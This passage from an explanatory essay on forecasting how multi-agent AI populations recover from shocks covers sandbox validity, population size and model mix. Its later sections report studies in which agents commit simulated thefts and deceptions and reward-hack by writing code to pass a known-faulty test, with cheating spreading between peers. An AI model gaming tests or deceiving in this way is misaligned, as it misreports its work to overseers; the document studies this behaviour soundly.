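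Some collective patterns are insensitive to errors about individuals, so Wu and colleagues do not reject simulation. In Thomas Schelling's model of housing, for example, segregated neighbourhoods emerge even when everyone has the same simple preferences. When agents vary too little, Wu and colleagues recommend limiting claims to qualitative patterns in the group, as 18 of the 21 papers did. By this standard, a sandbox whose agents vary too little might support the claim that stronger conformity slows recovery, but not an exact return time or critical mass.

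### What a sandbox leaves out

The remaining premise is that the two populations have no other relevant differences, or that the forecast adjusts for them. Reid and colleagues list five simplifications that make testing feasible but limit external validity.

| Simplification | What it can hide |
|---|---|
| Testing one type of agent in isolation | Failures that arise from interaction, such as similar models all making the same mistake |
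| Offering fewer actions and tools | Poor decisions about which tool to use and when |
| Using game-like scenarios | The unpredictability of real coordination, and decisions that change with context |
| Running for a short time | Behaviour that appears only after agents adapt to each other |
| Giving tidy, structured inputs | Mistakes in handling messy real-world information |

These blind spots can compound. For example, a sandbox with few tools and short runs gives agents little chance to discover that they can overload a shared tool. Adding realism helps only up to a point, because a complex simulation may resemble real systems in general but still be very hard to calibrate to a particular deployment.

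Reid and colleagues therefore recommend moving from simple simulations to a realistic sandbox, then to a small pilot, and finally to full deployment with monitoring. Operators should investigate any discrepancy before moving to the next stage. Even a pilot can mislead, because people may oversee it more closely than the full deployment, which can mask coordination failures. Reid and colleagues also suggest multiplying simulated failure rates by a safety factor.

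A broader objection is that no fixed sandbox can represent a society whose members keep changing it. *Static Sandboxes Are Inadequate* (Chen, Badshah and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents and their environment reshape each other, and that simulations with predefined tasks leave this out. The position paper does not measure how much accuracy is lost. The objection is weaker when the forecast covers a short period. If a population has to recover within twenty rounds, a slow change in its norms matters mainly if it happens between the sandbox test and the shock. A forecast should therefore state the date after which it no longer applies.

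### Adjusting for a known difference

When the two populations differ in a way that someone can measure, it may be possible to correct for it. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, consider a medical trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply to New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment works equally well in both cities for people of the same age, the solution is to take the effect for each age group in Los Angeles and average these effects using New York's age distribution. They call this a transport formula:

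P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z).

For an agent population, x is the shock, y is recovery and z is a condition that affects recovery, such as the agents' workload. P stands for probabilities in the sandbox and P\* for probabilities in the live deployment. The notation do(x) means that someone imposes the shock instead of waiting for it to occur. The formula multiplies the sandbox recovery rate at each workload by how common that workload is in the live deployment, then adds the results.

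Suppose a sandbox population recovers in 95% of runs under low load and 60% under high load. If 80% of sandbox runs have low load, the overall recovery rate is

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%.

If the live system has low load only 30% of the time, the forecast becomes

0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 60% = 70.5%.

The operator can read the live load from ordinary logs, so this correction does not require disturbing the live population at all.

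The formula requires coverage, meaning the sandbox has to include the conditions found live. If the experimenter had never tested high load, the formula would have no recovery rate for the 70% of live conditions that involve it. Live recovery could then be anywhere from 28.5%, if the population never recovers under high load, to 98.5%, if it always does. More runs under low load would not narrow that range.

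The formula also fails when the mechanism changes. Suppose that under high load the live agents must wait for a shared tool that the sandbox lacked, and recover only 40% of the time instead of 60%. True live recovery is then 56.5%, but the formula still gives 70.5%, and the error can't be detected from the data on load.

What the experimenter measures also matters. Suppose the experimenter recorded message length instead of load, because busy agents write shorter messages, and found shorter messages in the live deployment. If the live agents are busier, they will recover less often than the sandbox agents. But if a new prompt asked for brevity, recovery should still be 88%. The experimenter cannot tell from message length alone which explanation is right. Pearl and Bareinboim make the same point with language proficiency as a stand-in for age.

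They also show that the formula needs a different weighting when the treatment changes z. A false price, for example, might make agents send many extra queries and raise the load. If only 10% of live shocks were followed by low load, the forecast would fall from 70.5% to 63.5%. The operator would then need to know the load after a shock, which logs from quiet periods do not show. Logs of naturally occurring shocks might show it, as long as nothing else both causes the shocks and raises the load.

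Pearl and Bareinboim record such assumptions in selection diagrams, which are maps of cause and effect with a mark on every quantity whose mechanism might differ between the two populations. Leaving a quantity unmarked means assuming that it works the same way in both. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives a procedure for finding a transport formula from such a diagram whenever one exists. If every quantity is marked, the experiment adds nothing to what observing the live population already provides.

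Leaving a mark off is often hard to justify. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, points out that populations can differ in how common a condition is, in how strongly it affects the outcome, or in which causes operate at all. Reweighting corrects only for how common the condition is. In the load example, it corrects for high load being more common in the live system, but not for high load doing more damage there.

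### The extrapolator's circle

An operator could disturb the live population when it is busy to find out whether high load makes the damage worse. But that would measure live recovery directly, making the sandbox unnecessary. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle. Trott explains in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book *Across the Boundaries*, that showing a model resembles its target closely enough may require already knowing the answer about the target.

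Steel replies that a partial comparison can be enough if it focuses on the stages where important differences are likely. His main example is aflatoxin, a mould toxin that causes cancer in rats but has not been found to do so in mice. Researchers could not ethically expose people to it, so they compared how rats, mice and humans process it. Mice detoxify it very effectively in the second phase of metabolism, while rats and humans do not. Human cells in the laboratory also developed the same kind of mutation as rats. Researchers could therefore conclude that the rat was the better model without tracing the whole process in people.

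It is most informative to compare the sandbox and live populations at a late stage that the entire effect has to pass through, because any earlier difference that blocks the effect will show up there. For example, agents can recover from a false price only if they receive a correction, accept it and quote the right price again. An operator could check live logs of ordinary corrections to see how often agents then quote the corrected price. If they do so about as often as in the sandbox, differences in how messages reach them probably don't matter much for recovery.

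Khosrowi argues that this method, which Steel calls comparative process tracing, is much less useful for predicting something that has never happened in the target population. People had already been exposed to aflatoxin, so researchers had human data on both exposure and cancer. But if a health agency wants to know whether free bed nets will reduce malaria in a region that has never had them, existing data can't show whether people will hang the nets over their beds or use them for fishing. The same problem arises with an agent population that has never faced a certain kind of shock. Steel's method also shows only whether a cause matters in the target population, so it would not by itself provide a recovery rate.

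Khosrowi suggests examining parts of the process separately. Researchers could test the insecticide on local mosquitoes and ask residents how they would use the nets, although their answers might be unreliable. Operators of agent populations have a better option. They can copy live agents with their current prompts and memories, and give the copies a false price outside the deployment. This would show how individual agents respond to a new kind of shock without exposing the live population to it. Whether the population would recover also depends on the number of agents and which of them see each other's messages.

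## Population size

Anthropic's experiments with agent swarms used 10 to 80 agents, while a live deployment may hold thousands. In a larger population, random choices average out, so chance has less influence. But each agent may also have more partners, see a longer list of other agents' opinions, or hear about a smaller share of what happens. Averaging works in much the same way in most populations, while these other changes depend on the deployment's design.

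### How chance fades

A finite-size effect is a difference in behaviour that occurs because a population is small, and that shrinks as the population grows. For example, if N agents each toss a coin to choose between two options, the typical lean towards one option is 1/√N, which is 0.14 for 50 agents and 0.014 for 5,000.

In the two-option model, agents also copy each other, so chance leans last longer. Near an even split, each choice has about a one-in-two chance of changing the lean m by 2/N. This adds a variance of 2/N per unit of time. Meanwhile recovery shrinks the lean at the rate 1 − β, and therefore shrinks the variance at twice that rate. The two balance when the typical lean is about

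1/√(N(1 − β)).

With β = 0.8, the typical lean falls from about 0.3 for 50 agents to 0.07 for 1,000 and 0.007 for 100,000. A shock of 0.1 is undetectable in a single run with 50 agents but obvious in a single run with 100,000. The recovery rate, 1 − β, does not depend on the number of agents. If β is the same in both populations, a sandbox of 50 agents gives roughly the right return time for 100,000, as long as the experimenter averages enough runs.

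Chance matters much more when a population can settle on either option. With β = 1.5 and no shock, ten agents that start with nine backing A take an average of about 64 choices each to reach nine backing B. For 100 agents, a comparable reversal takes about two million choices each, because the waiting time grows exponentially with N. A ten-agent sandbox would therefore make this population look unstable, although a large population almost never reverses by chance.

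### Conventions in groups of different sizes

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* measured finite-size effects in populations of two to many thousands of language-model agents. In this version of the naming game, randomly paired agents choose between two words, and both gain 100 points if the words match or lose 50 if they don't. An agent's prompt lists its last five encounters and never mentions a wider population.

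Running thousands of language-model agents would have been very expensive, so the researchers replaced each agent with a lookup table. With two words and up to five remembered encounters, an agent can have 1,365 possible memories. For each memory, the researchers recorded the probability the model gave each word, and the simulated agents drew their words from these stored probabilities. As a check, the researchers had one model, Phi-4, answer 1,000 times for each of 64 memories. Its answers differed significantly from the stored probabilities for four of them, about as many as chance would produce.

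They built such tables for Qwen QwQ-32B, Phi-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, using eleven word pairs. Even groups of 24 behaved in ways that the agents' initial preferences did not predict. When the choice was between "her" and "his", Qwen and Phi populations settled on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama populations settled on "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly the same preferences.

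Larger populations were more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended with "African" rose from 62.6% to 72.0%, 98.1% and 100% as the population increased across four sizes. Above a certain size, every run that reached consensus ended with the same word. That size was 2 for Llama with "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for Qwen with "Black" and "White". In a small group, a word that gains an early lead by chance soon fills most agents' memories. Chance differences average out in a large group, so a slight but systematic advantage decides the outcome.

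The researchers explained this with a mean-field model. If x_k is the share of agents with memory k, then

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j).

P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after it meets an agent with memory j. The double sum counts the agents that have memory k after an encounter, and the first term removes those that had it before. Time is scaled so that each agent has an average of one encounter per unit of time.

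For resilience, the equation's most useful prediction is how a consensus responds to a small disturbance. The researchers calculated the equation's largest eigenvalue, λ, which is the growth rate of the most persistent small disturbance. If λ is negative, the consensus recovers at the rate −λ. The table gives some of their values and the outcome each implies for a very large population.

| Model and words | λ, consensus on first word | λ, consensus on second word | Outcome after a small disturbance |
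|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, "her" and "his" | −0.77 | −0.62 | Either consensus recovers |
| Qwen, "man" and "woman" | −0.03 | −0.45 | Both recover, with return times of about 36 and 2 |
| Llama, "American" and "Mexican" | 0.30 | −0.29 | Only "Mexican" recovers |
| Llama, "less" and "more" | 0.21 | 0.17 | Neither recovers |

In the last row, small Llama populations always agreed on either "less" or "more", but large ones increasingly failed to agree. An experimenter who tested only a few agents in a sandbox would have wrongly concluded that large populations also reliably reach a consensus.

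### Critical mass in groups of different sizes

*Indirect tipping*, by largely the same researchers, tested whether critical mass also depends on population size. Every ordinary agent began with a history of agreement on one word, while a committed minority always used another. The researchers searched, to the nearest percentage point, for the smallest minority that moved the whole population to its word within 1,000 rounds. They used smaller models than before (Qwen2.5-7B, Phi-4, Llama-3.2-3B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1), and agents remembered three encounters.

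In small populations, the critical mass could vary substantially from run to run. As the population grew, it rose in some cases and fell in others, depending on the model and the words, and eventually settled at the value a mean-field model predicts. The mean-field model accounts for the committed minority by adding a term for encounters with agents that never change their choice.

A small sandbox can make a population seem more or less resistant to change than it will be live, so no single safety factor corrects for size. An experimenter can instead repeat the measurement at increasing sizes until the result stops changing. That result also depends on which word the population already uses and which one the minority promotes, so a critical mass measured for one alternative word may be wrong for another, even in the same population.

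### Conformity that weakens as groups grow

In both of these studies, an agent's prompt is the same length regardless of population size. But in the experiments by De Marzo and colleagues, the prompt includes a list of opinions that grows with the population. As the list grew, the conformity strength β of most models fell.

Adding agents reduces random fluctuations, but it can still make a majority less stable if it also weakens the agents' tendency to follow the majority (β). Suppose β is 1.5 with 50 agents but 0.9 with 1,000. The smaller population keeps its large majority, while the larger one drifts back to an even split.

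De Marzo and colleagues summarise the decline with a critical group size, above which agents can't reach unanimity in a reasonable time. When everyone backs A, the two-option model gives an agent a probability of about e^(−2β) of choosing B anyway. In a population of N there are then about Ne^(−2β) dissenters at any moment. Unanimity is common only if this number is below about one, which requires

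β > ½ ln N.

The critical size is the N at which a model's falling β meets this rising threshold. It was about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was well above the threshold even at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. The time to reach unanimity grows logarithmically with N below the critical size and exponentially above it. Evidence on these times is limited for large groups, with only one run of 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents.

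In one demonstration, 150 Llama agents each made about ten choices. If they had not all agreed by then, they split into groups according to the option they supported, and the process began again. Over several rounds, the population broke up into smaller groups that stayed together. One subgroup of 25 agreed quickly.

The critical size depends on requiring unanimity. At 30 agents, the threshold for β is 1.7, where the two-option model still predicts a majority of about 96%. An operator who needs only nine in ten agents to quote the correct price could go well beyond the critical size and still meet that requirement.

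### Is the limit in the population or the prompt?

Itkin argues that this limit comes from how agents perceive a long list of opinions. In the two-option model, the threshold of β = 1 is the same for every N, so a growing population can lose its majority only if its agents respond more weakly. When Itkin repeated the measurement with the original prompt and six models, agents still followed a three-to-one majority in long lists, but some models became less sensitive to narrow majorities.

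Itkin found no critical size for Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2, because they in effect counted perfectly, or for DeepSeek, because its β stayed at about 1.9. The estimated critical size was about 900 agents for GPT-4o and about 1,600 for GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4o had a β of about 7, far higher than DeepSeek's, yet it lost consensus first. A high β in a small sandbox is therefore weak evidence about a large population, and how β changes with list length matters more.

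Itkin's figure of 900 for GPT-4o and De Marzo and colleagues' figure of 80 are estimates of different thresholds. Itkin's is the group size at which a majority disappears (β = 1), and De Marzo and colleagues' is the size at which unanimity disappears (β = ½ ln N). Itkin also warns that his method overestimates β in small groups.

The best evidence for Itkin's explanation is an experiment in which he added the number of supporters of each option to the prompt but left the agents' social decision unchanged. GPT-4o's β then stopped falling with group size, and the critical size disappeared.

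However, De Marzo and colleagues found no major loss of accuracy in simple counting tasks as lists grew, and link the decline to the social setting and the prompt. In Itkin's control, GPT-4o's sensitivity also stayed the same at every size when he asked only which opinion was more common. Itkin takes this as support, though together the two results may mean that models can count a long list when asked but don't always do so when choosing an opinion. In either case, a live interface with a running tally could keep β constant at sizes where a raw list would not.

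### When a cheap substitute for the agents works

Itkin's wider aim was to replace each language-model agent with a surrogate, a small statistical model with 2 to 12 parameters. He fitted the surrogate to between a few hundred and a few thousand of the language model's decisions, and it can simulate a population of any size on a laptop. Whether the surrogate's error shrinks as the population grows depends mainly on what each agent perceives.

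| What agents react to | Example | Error of a surrogate based on the average agent |
|---|---|---|
| A signal shared by everyone | One public price index | Falls as 1/√N |
| A signal shared within a community | A separate price feed for each region | Stops falling with N, but falls as 1/√B with the number of communities, B |
| A local signal | Messages from direct contacts | Depends on who is in contact with whom, and may grow with N |

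For instance, if 25 regional feeds each contain an independent error, there are only 25 errors to average whether each region has 100 agents or 10,000, so adding agents to each region doesn't help. Itkin found that a surrogate that models each community separately removes this error. For local signals, the surrogate has to represent pairs of agents in contact, as well as the agents' memories if they are long.

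An error can also persist as the population grows if agents' responses level off. Suppose each agent can handle at most 10 requests an hour, and half the agents receive 5 while the other half receive 15. The average load is 10, so a surrogate based on the average agent predicts that every request is handled. The real agents handle 5 and 10, or 7.5 on average. The surrogate therefore overestimates by 2.5 requests per agent, whether there are a hundred agents or a million.

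Itkin tested the rule on decisions by DeepSeek agents acting as households in the simulated economy EconAgent. All five of his predictions held for consumption decisions, where the response was nearly linear, but two of the five failed for work decisions, where the response levelled off. The error stayed at 0.018 as N grew from 100 to 3,200, and Itkin later calculated that the levelling-off alone would produce an error of that size. In a wider test, the main predictions held for 12 of 13 sets of decisions from models by five developers. He wrote the predictions down before the tests but published them with the results, so nobody else can confirm that they came first.

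The later study *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (Itkin, 2026) fitted surrogates to groups of 16 agents, adjusted them on groups of 32, and forecast opinions over three rounds in groups of 16, 32, 64 and 128. For the two models with the most complete data, the error did not fall consistently as groups grew. This doesn't refute the rule, because the amount of training data stayed the same at every size, and errors from a poor fit do not average out in larger groups. In 9 of the 23 combinations of model and question, the training responses were also all identical, so the surrogates had little to learn from.

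Itkin also shows that a surrogate that predicts individuals better does not always predict the group better. He reanalysed 9,455 published runs with 32 agents each. Adding opinions from earlier rounds improved predictions of an agent's next opinion in 15 of 16 settings, but did not clearly improve forecasts of the group's average opinion. In one setting with Llama agents, which he picked as an illustration, adding information about neighbours' opinions reduced the individual error (log loss) from 0.183 to 0.145 but raised the error in the group's average opinion from 0.421 to 0.531. When a surrogate generates a whole run, its early mistakes become inputs to later predictions. An experimenter therefore has to compare its forecasts with real groups of more than one size.

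### How far a mechanism reaches

A population may also stop recovering because the message that would correct an agent no longer reaches it. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies*, propose a way to predict such failures before a large run. They write the effect of a social mechanism in a population of N agents as

E(N) = Σ_j q_j(N) Δ_j(N) + interactions.

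Each j is a route by which the mechanism can influence a decision. The exposure q_j is how often the route reaches a decision, and the response Δ_j is how much that route changes behaviour when it does. An experimenter can often work out the exposure from the sandbox's code and measure the response by giving an agent single decisions to make.

The clearest example is gossip among simple rule-based agents, whose rules were the same in every condition. A victim of bad behaviour tells four randomly chosen agents. When the population grew from 10 to 1,000, the share of decisions that relevant gossip reached fell from 0.75 to 0.013, and its effect almost vanished. With a public record instead of private messages, that share stayed near 0.93 and the effect near −0.48. Dividing the effect by the share gives a response of about −0.52 per exposure. Multiplying this response by the shares for private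 messages gives an estimated effect of −0.39 for 10 agents and −0.007 for 1,000.

Wu and Xiao also predicted that the population size at which gossip begins to fail is proportional to fτ, where f is the number of agents each report reaches and τ is the number of rounds it lasts. In simulations with unlimited memory, this size grew as fτ to the power 1.00, with an uncertainty range of 0.97 to 1.04. An earlier test didn't match the prediction, giving an exponent of 0.245. Its agents could store only 20 reports, so new reports probably pushed out old ones before they expired. But the second test also changed the definition of failure, so it doesn't prove that limited memory caused the earlier result.

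The same reasoning could apply to recovery. Suppose each sandbox agent corrects a false price by messaging four others, and each message stays in the recipient's prompt for ten rounds, so that fτ = 40. If recovery begins to fail at 60 agents, it should begin to fail at about 600 in a deployment where messages reach eight agents and last 50 rounds (fτ = 400), provided the deployed agents respond to corrections in the same way.

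Cooperation based on returning favours collapsed as the population grew from 20 to 40 agents, because randomly paired agents no longer met the same partner often enough. When agents kept the same neighbours on a grid, a stable minority of cooperators survived at every population size from 10 to 100,000.

For language models, the effect of population size also depends on how the prompt presents the information. Wu and Xiao asked models whether to give part of their money to a partner whom other participants had reported for keeping a donation. When the prompt gave only the number of reports, they detected no effect of the stated population size. When it also gave the percentage, population size affected the decisions of both model families tested, abruptly in one and gradually in the other. The count prompts used milder language than the percentage prompts, so the comparison is not exact.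 Still, a sandbox that shows only counts could miss a size effect that appears in live use because the interface displays percentages.

They then ran the whole mechanism with language-model agents and one scripted defector. Among 8 agents, gossip led to ten refusals to give. Among 64, the agents' attitudes had not changed, but in all 945 decisions the gossip had not reached the agent deciding whether to give.

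The method's record on outside tests is mixed. In an existing software library of cooperation games, all 20 predicted values matched the results exactly, but that system involves no chance, so the match confirms little beyond a correct analysis of the code. In a published model with limited memory, the predicted kind of failure occurred, but at 2 to 2.5 times the predicted population size. In a test with language models, the predictions held for a model that responded gradually to percentages but failed for one with a sharp threshold. The predictions were logged in advance, though not with an independent registry. An operator could reasonably use the method to decide which population sizes to test, but not to set an exact limit.

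### More partners can mean less stability

So far, adding agents has mostly diluted each agent's influence. In the two-option model, each agent exerts a pull of β/N on any other, so the total pull stays at β as the population grows. If added agents instead increase the total pull, growth can make a stable population unstable.

In 1972 the ecologist Robert May gave a criterion for this in systems with random interactions. Suppose there are S agents, and each, left alone, returns to normal at a rate of 1. Any agent influences any other with probability C. The strengths of these influences are random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. For large S, the system recovers from small shocks if

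σ√(SC) < 1.

Each agent receives about SC influences. Some push it one way and some the other, so they partly cancel, as coin tosses do, and their combined size grows as √(SC) rather than SC. When this combined push, σ√(SC), exceeds the agent's own tendency to recover, small disturbances can amplify each other. The recovery rate is approximately 1 − σ√(SC).

With σ = 0.1 and C = 0.2, the criterion gives these results:

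| Agents (S) | Partners per agent (SC) | σ√(SC) | Return time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 0.32 | 1.5 |
| 200 | 40 | 0.63 | 2.7 |
| 450 | 90 | 0.95 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 1.41 | Never returns |

The threshold is 500 agents. A sandbox of 50 would recover quickly and show little sign of trouble, and even at 200 the return time has not quite doubled. Each agent has twenty times as many interactions in a population of 1,000 as in one of 50, though the interactions are no stronger.

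If each agent keeps ten partners, C falls to 0.01 in a population of 1,000, SC stays at 10, and σ√(SC) is 0.32 at both sizes. An operator who limits the number of partners each agent can have may therefore be able to grow the population without losing stability, at least if the agents' interactions resemble those in May's model.

AI agents may not fit May's model, which assumes that influences average out to zero, because agents that imitate each other all push in the same direction. If an agent has 10 partners and each has a positive influence of 0.1, the total is 1, which equals the agent's tendency to recover. Random influences of the same strength would give only 0.32. An experimenter therefore needs to measure the average influence between agents as well as how much it varies.

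### What to hold fixed and what to measure

To predict how a larger live population will recover, a sandbox should give each agent the same circumstances as a live agent. If live agents have 20 partners each, sandbox agents should too. The sandbox should also present information in the live format, whether that is a list, a count or a percentage. Matching the number of partners can set a minimum sandbox size, because agents with 200 partners each need a population of at least 201.

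Some circumstances inevitably change with size, but measuring their effect may not require a full-size population. To estimate β for 5,000 agents, an experimenter can show a single agent many lists of 4,999 opinions with different majorities and record its choices. If β is 0.8 for a list of 49 and 0.6 for a list of 4,999, the two-option model predicts that the return time will fall from 5 to 2.5 and the typical chance lean from about 0.3 to 0.02. For messages, the experimenter can calculate from the code what share of decisions a correction will reach, then measure how one agent responds to it.

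These predictions need checking at several sizes, such as 50, 100, 200 and 400 agents. If the results approach the mean-field value and stay there, extrapolation is reasonable as long as the agents' circumstances stay the same. If the results are still changing at the largest size, the experimenter has no good basis for predicting the result at 5,000 agents. Even a stable result can fail to hold if the live population reaches a limit that the sandbox never approached, such as the capacity of a shared tool.

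Each naming-game population in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* and *Indirect tipping* was also homogeneous, with every agent outside any committed minority running on the same model. The population sizes at which outcomes became predictable and the critical masses both differed between models. Neither study measured them in a mixed population, such as one might find on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

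## Model mix and version turnover

A sandbox estimate can be wrong at launch if the live population runs on a different mix of models, or become wrong later if developers replace some of those models.

### Five worlds of ten agents

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) compared four single-model populations with a mixed one. Its simulated town has more than 40 places and 120 tools, which agents use to talk, vote on laws, transfer credits or attack each other. Agents die if they run out of energy or if the others vote to remove them. Each world began with ten agents, with the same roles across worlds, and ran for 15 days. The mixed world had three Gemini agents, three Grok agents, two Claude agents and two GPT-5-mini agents.

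The table counts thefts, assaults and arson, all of which the rules forbid, as a share of all actions.

| Model | Survivors in its own world | Violations in its own world | Violations in the mixed world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0% | 0.04% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The agents in the Grok world died out within four days. The GPT-5-mini agents broke few rules and never voted, so they presumably ran out of energy. In the mixed world, three of the ten agents survived.

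Grok agents broke the rules about a tenth as often in a mixed-model world as in a Grok-only world. The two Claude agents in the mixed world committed three violations in 8,168 actions, while the Claude-only world had none. Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's alignment depends partly on the population around it.

The study ran each configuration several times and reports one representative run per world. The broad outcomes were consistent between runs, but the numbers varied. If "several" means three, an outcome that never appeared could still occur in up to 63% of runs (at 95% confidence). The study shows that identical starting conditions can lead to very different societies, but an operator can't use it to estimate how often each outcome occurs.

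The smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. In the mixed world, the three Gemini agents had violation rates of 7.8%, 3.1% and 0.6%, a much wider range than the gap between 5.3% and 4.2%. One agent committed all three of the Claude violations. The drop for Grok is harder to attribute to chance, though its rate in the Grok world covers only the few days before all the agents died.

The effect of peers also depended on the measure. Gemini agents committed fewer violations per action in the mixed world than in the Gemini world. But three of them committed 10 confirmed deceptions in the mixed world, while all ten agents in the Gemini world committed 5 in total. The search for deceptions was uneven across worlds, so the comparison of deception counts is only suggestive.

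### Why single-model results do not average

Results from the four single-model worlds overpredict both survival and violations in the mixed world. Applying each model's survival rate in its own world to the mixed world's ten agents gives five expected survivors, but only three survived. Applying each model's violation rate per action to the number of actions its agents took in the mixed world gives about 385 violations, compared with the 237 that occurred.

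One run can't show that these particular errors would recur, but there is a general reason to expect errors. A single-model test measures only how agents respond to copies of themselves, while agents in a mixed population also respond to other models.

In a simple example, half the agents run on model A and half on model B, and a and b are the distances that a shock has moved each half from its normal condition. Left alone, an agent returns to normal at a rate of 1, but displaced neighbours pull it away again:

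da/dt = −a + ½(k_AA a + k_AB b)

db/dt = −b + ½(k_BA a + k_BB b)

Here k_AB is how strongly A agents follow B agents, and the other three k's work the same way. A population of A agents alone recovers at the rate 1 − k_AA, so single-model tests reveal k_AA and k_BB but neither k_AB nor k_BA. If k_AA and k_BB are both 0.8, each model on its own has a return time of 5. The mixed population could do almost anything:

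| k_AB and k_BA | Return time of the mixed population |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 1.1 | 20 |
| 1.4 | Never returns |

Testing four models separately leaves out the twelve influences between them. The transport formula doesn't solve this problem unless the sandbox included mixed populations, because an agent's response depends on the mix of models around it as well as on its own model.

Averaging the models' β values works when agents respond to their peers in the same way regardless of which model those peers run on. In the two-option model, if every agent sees the whole population and all agents choose equally often, the population returns to an even split between the options at a rate of 1 minus the average β. A population that is half β = 0.6 and half β = 1.2 therefore recovers, although the second half on its own would tip toward one option. Return times can't be averaged in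 this way. Models with β = 0.5 and β = 0.9 have return times of 2 and 10, but an equal mix of them has a return time of 3.3, not the average of 6.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) directly measured the influence of peers in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code merely to pass this test, so an honest agent could either accept the failure or report the fault.

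Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats only partly prevented copying. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated.

Even in the first round, when the record was empty and agents had no bad example to follow, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a single sentence that told teams the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. Without that sentence, only 4 of 68 team agents cheated. A sandbox that paraphrases the live instructions could easily omit such a sentence.

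Susceptibility varied widely between models. With one accepted cheat in the record, GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This ranking may not hold elsewhere, as Vaid notes that another 2026 study found that an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent had six neighbours, and planted one cheater and 64 honest agents in each network. On one problem, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share was 12% after three rounds. On another problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread also depended on the task.

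All the agents in these networks ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. A standard epidemic model suggests what might happen if some of them ran on a model that never copies a cheat. Suppose that in an all-susceptible population each cheater directly leads R = 2.4 others to cheat, and that contacts are random. If a share s of agents is resistant, each cheater leads only R(1 − s) others to cheat, and the share z of susceptible agents that eventually cheat satisfies

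z = 1 − e^(−R(1−s)z).

| Resistant agents | Cheaters predicted by averaging the two models | Cheaters in the epidemic model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88% | 88% |
| 30% | 62% | 48% |
| 50% | 44% | 16% |
| 60% | 35% | Almost none |

When more than 58% of agents are resistant, each cheater leads fewer than one other agent to cheat, and the cheating dies out. Averaging does not reveal this threshold. The 58% figure depends on an invented value of R, and the threshold would be lower if resistant agents also posted warnings.

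Replacing agents can also help. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Much of the habit was apparently in the agent's conversation history, so replacing the agent cleared it.

### Agents that fail together

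Agents can fail together without influencing each other, because copies of one model tend to make the same choices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that 18 of 30 agents starting a software project gave a code branch the same name. In another experiment, agents sharing a job queue all checked it constantly to try to get their work through. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

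The effect on a population follows from a short calculation. Let each of N agents fail with probability p, let any two agents' failures have correlation ρ, and let X_i be 1 if agent i fails and 0 if it doesn't. Each X_i has variance p(1 − p), and each pair has covariance ρp(1 − p). The failing share is the average of the X_i, so its variance is the sum of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, divided by N²:

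Var = p(1 − p)[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N].

For p = 0.1 and N = 100, the standard deviation of the failing share is 3 percentage points if failures are independent (ρ = 0) and about 17 if ρ = 0.3. With 10,000 agents, it falls to 0.3 points at ρ = 0 but remains above 16 at ρ = 0.3, because adding agents shrinks only the variance term that contains N. At ρ = 0.3, the failing share among 100 agents varies about as much as it would among three independent agents.

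The formula gives the typical size of the swings, but resilience often depends on how frequently very large swings occur. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, a 2026 model of when multi-agent systems help, shows that pairwise correlation does not determine that frequency. The three patterns below all have p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.3 in a large population.

| Pattern of failure | Chance that over 20% fail at once | Chance that over 50% fail at once |
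|---|---|---|
| All fail on 3% of occasions, none on 27%, and a tenth on the rest | 3% | 3% |
| 37% fail on 27% of occasions, and none on the rest | 27% | 0% |
| Just over half fail on 14% of occasions, and about 3% on the rest | 14% | 14% |

The pattern in the top row matches a simplification in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), where agents act identically with probability ρ and independently otherwise. The pattern in the middle row is the safest of the three for a population that can recover as long as half its agents still work, but the worst for one that can tolerate only 20% failing.

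Rare joint failures are also easy to miss. If a population follows the pattern in the top row, an experimenter who runs 20 independent tests has a 54% chance of never seeing all the agents fail together.

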